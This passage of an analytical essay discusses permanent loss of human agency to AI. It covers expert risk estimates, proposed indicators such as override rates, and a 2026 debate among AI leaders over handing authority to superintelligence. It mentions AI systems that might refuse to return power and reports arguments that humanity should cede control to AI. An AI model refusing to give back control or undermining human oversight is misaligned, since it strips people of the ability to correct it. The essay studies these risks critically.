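RAND's interview gives three possible reasons why it would be hard for people to take back control from AI systems. The systems would have to choose to return power, and might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from a great many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

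The cost of reversing a loss doesn't by itself make the loss permanent. Poland abandoned its program for sorting the unemployed after five years, and Australia ended Robodebt, although each was a single system that replaced work people still knew how to do. People can also relearn skills, especially if machines teach them. The strongest explanation for a permanent loss is that the machines, or their owners, would refuse to give up control and nobody else would have enough power to force them.

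Kulveit and colleagues need an explanation of this kind because they warn of a loss that is effectively irreversible. Danaher doesn't need one, because a society whose people lived passively for fifty years would have failed its own values during that time, even if their grandchildren recovered.

Expert opinion offers little guidance on whether such losses are permanent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to estimate the harm that 24 risks from AI would do by 2030. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the others' anonymous answers and reasons. One risk was the loss of human agency and autonomy, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI and losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life.

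If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With cost-effective precautions, every risk still had at least a 5% chance, but only five stayed above 10%. Loss of agency was not one of the five, so the experts' average estimate for it with these precautions was between about 5% and 10%.

For that estimate, the experts judged severity by ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to privacy, rights and democratic norms. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. None of the ten kinds was a decline in how often people act as responsible agents, so the estimate doesn't measure a civilisation-level loss of agency. The situation of the comfortable passengers in *WALL-E*, for example, might hardly have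 counted as harm on this scale.

Some experts worried about recovery. One feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn off. Another cited gradual disempowerment to support a 10% estimate of catastrophe, or 5% with precautions. But a forecast that ends in 2030 can't show whether a loss would be permanent. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

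### What governments could measure now

Researchers have proposed warning signs so that people can act before a loss becomes permanent. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. RAND researchers are developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

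Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each institution. In the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. In government, they would track how much AI contributes to legislation and legal processes. In culture, they would track how much of what people read and watch comes from AI.

Government offices could collect the override rate and the time per case almost immediately, because their software usually records who changed a decision and when. A low override rate is hard to interpret, as it was in the Polish job centres. To check whether staff were still thinking, an office could occasionally insert recommendations it knew to be wrong and withdraw them before they affected anyone. The technical fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test, and the staff did well.

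Lists of government AI systems already exist, but they would be more useful if each entry included the number of people affected every year and whether an official could change the result. Statistical offices also publish labour's share of national income. AI's share is much harder to calculate, because there is no agreed way to divide the credit when, for example, a claims handler settles twice as many cases with an AI assistant's help. Parliaments could require members to disclose when AI drafts a bill, although a disclosure wouldn't show how carefully anyone had read the bill.

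Researchers could fairly easily measure whether losses in different domains tend to fall on the same people. The German survey behind the research on work and politics could include questions about how much control people have at work, whether they were able to dispute an official decision, and which private decisions they leave to an assistant.

None of these figures directly measures influence. A partial substitute would be how long it takes to correct an automated system after the first serious complaint. In the Dutch childcare scandal, this took years. If the delay grew from one scandal to the next, people would be losing influence even if they eventually won every case.

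### Should people hand over control on purpose?

The arguments so far mostly concern agency that people lose unintentionally. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies publicly debated giving it up deliberately.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Her account relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. By the same reasoning, they think it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to give AI control once it can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone.

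Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept handing society over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

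Anthropic answered that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

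Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. AI companies also compete for customers and public approval, so all these public statements are weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

Some people in the industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it good, as The Harvard Crimson reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone building AI at a large laboratory who would prefer a different future but sees no alternative once superintelligence exists.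 Such beliefs could help bring about the handover, since people are less likely to resist something they consider unavoidable.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is reasonable for any single task, and resembles Danaher's concession about the car. But much of government consists of tasks, such as assessing benefit claims, setting bail and drafting regulations, and a state could automate them one at a time. Boudreaux warns that millions of sensible delegations could leave no human really deciding anything.

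Amodei accepts some limits, saying companies may need to slow or stop automation that severely disrupts jobs or that lets AI develop its successors without adequate human supervision. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That could greatly reduce the risk that machines refuse to return power. It would do much less to stop officials approving decisions they don't understand, because this can happen with far simpler programs, such as the one that flagged Dutch parents.
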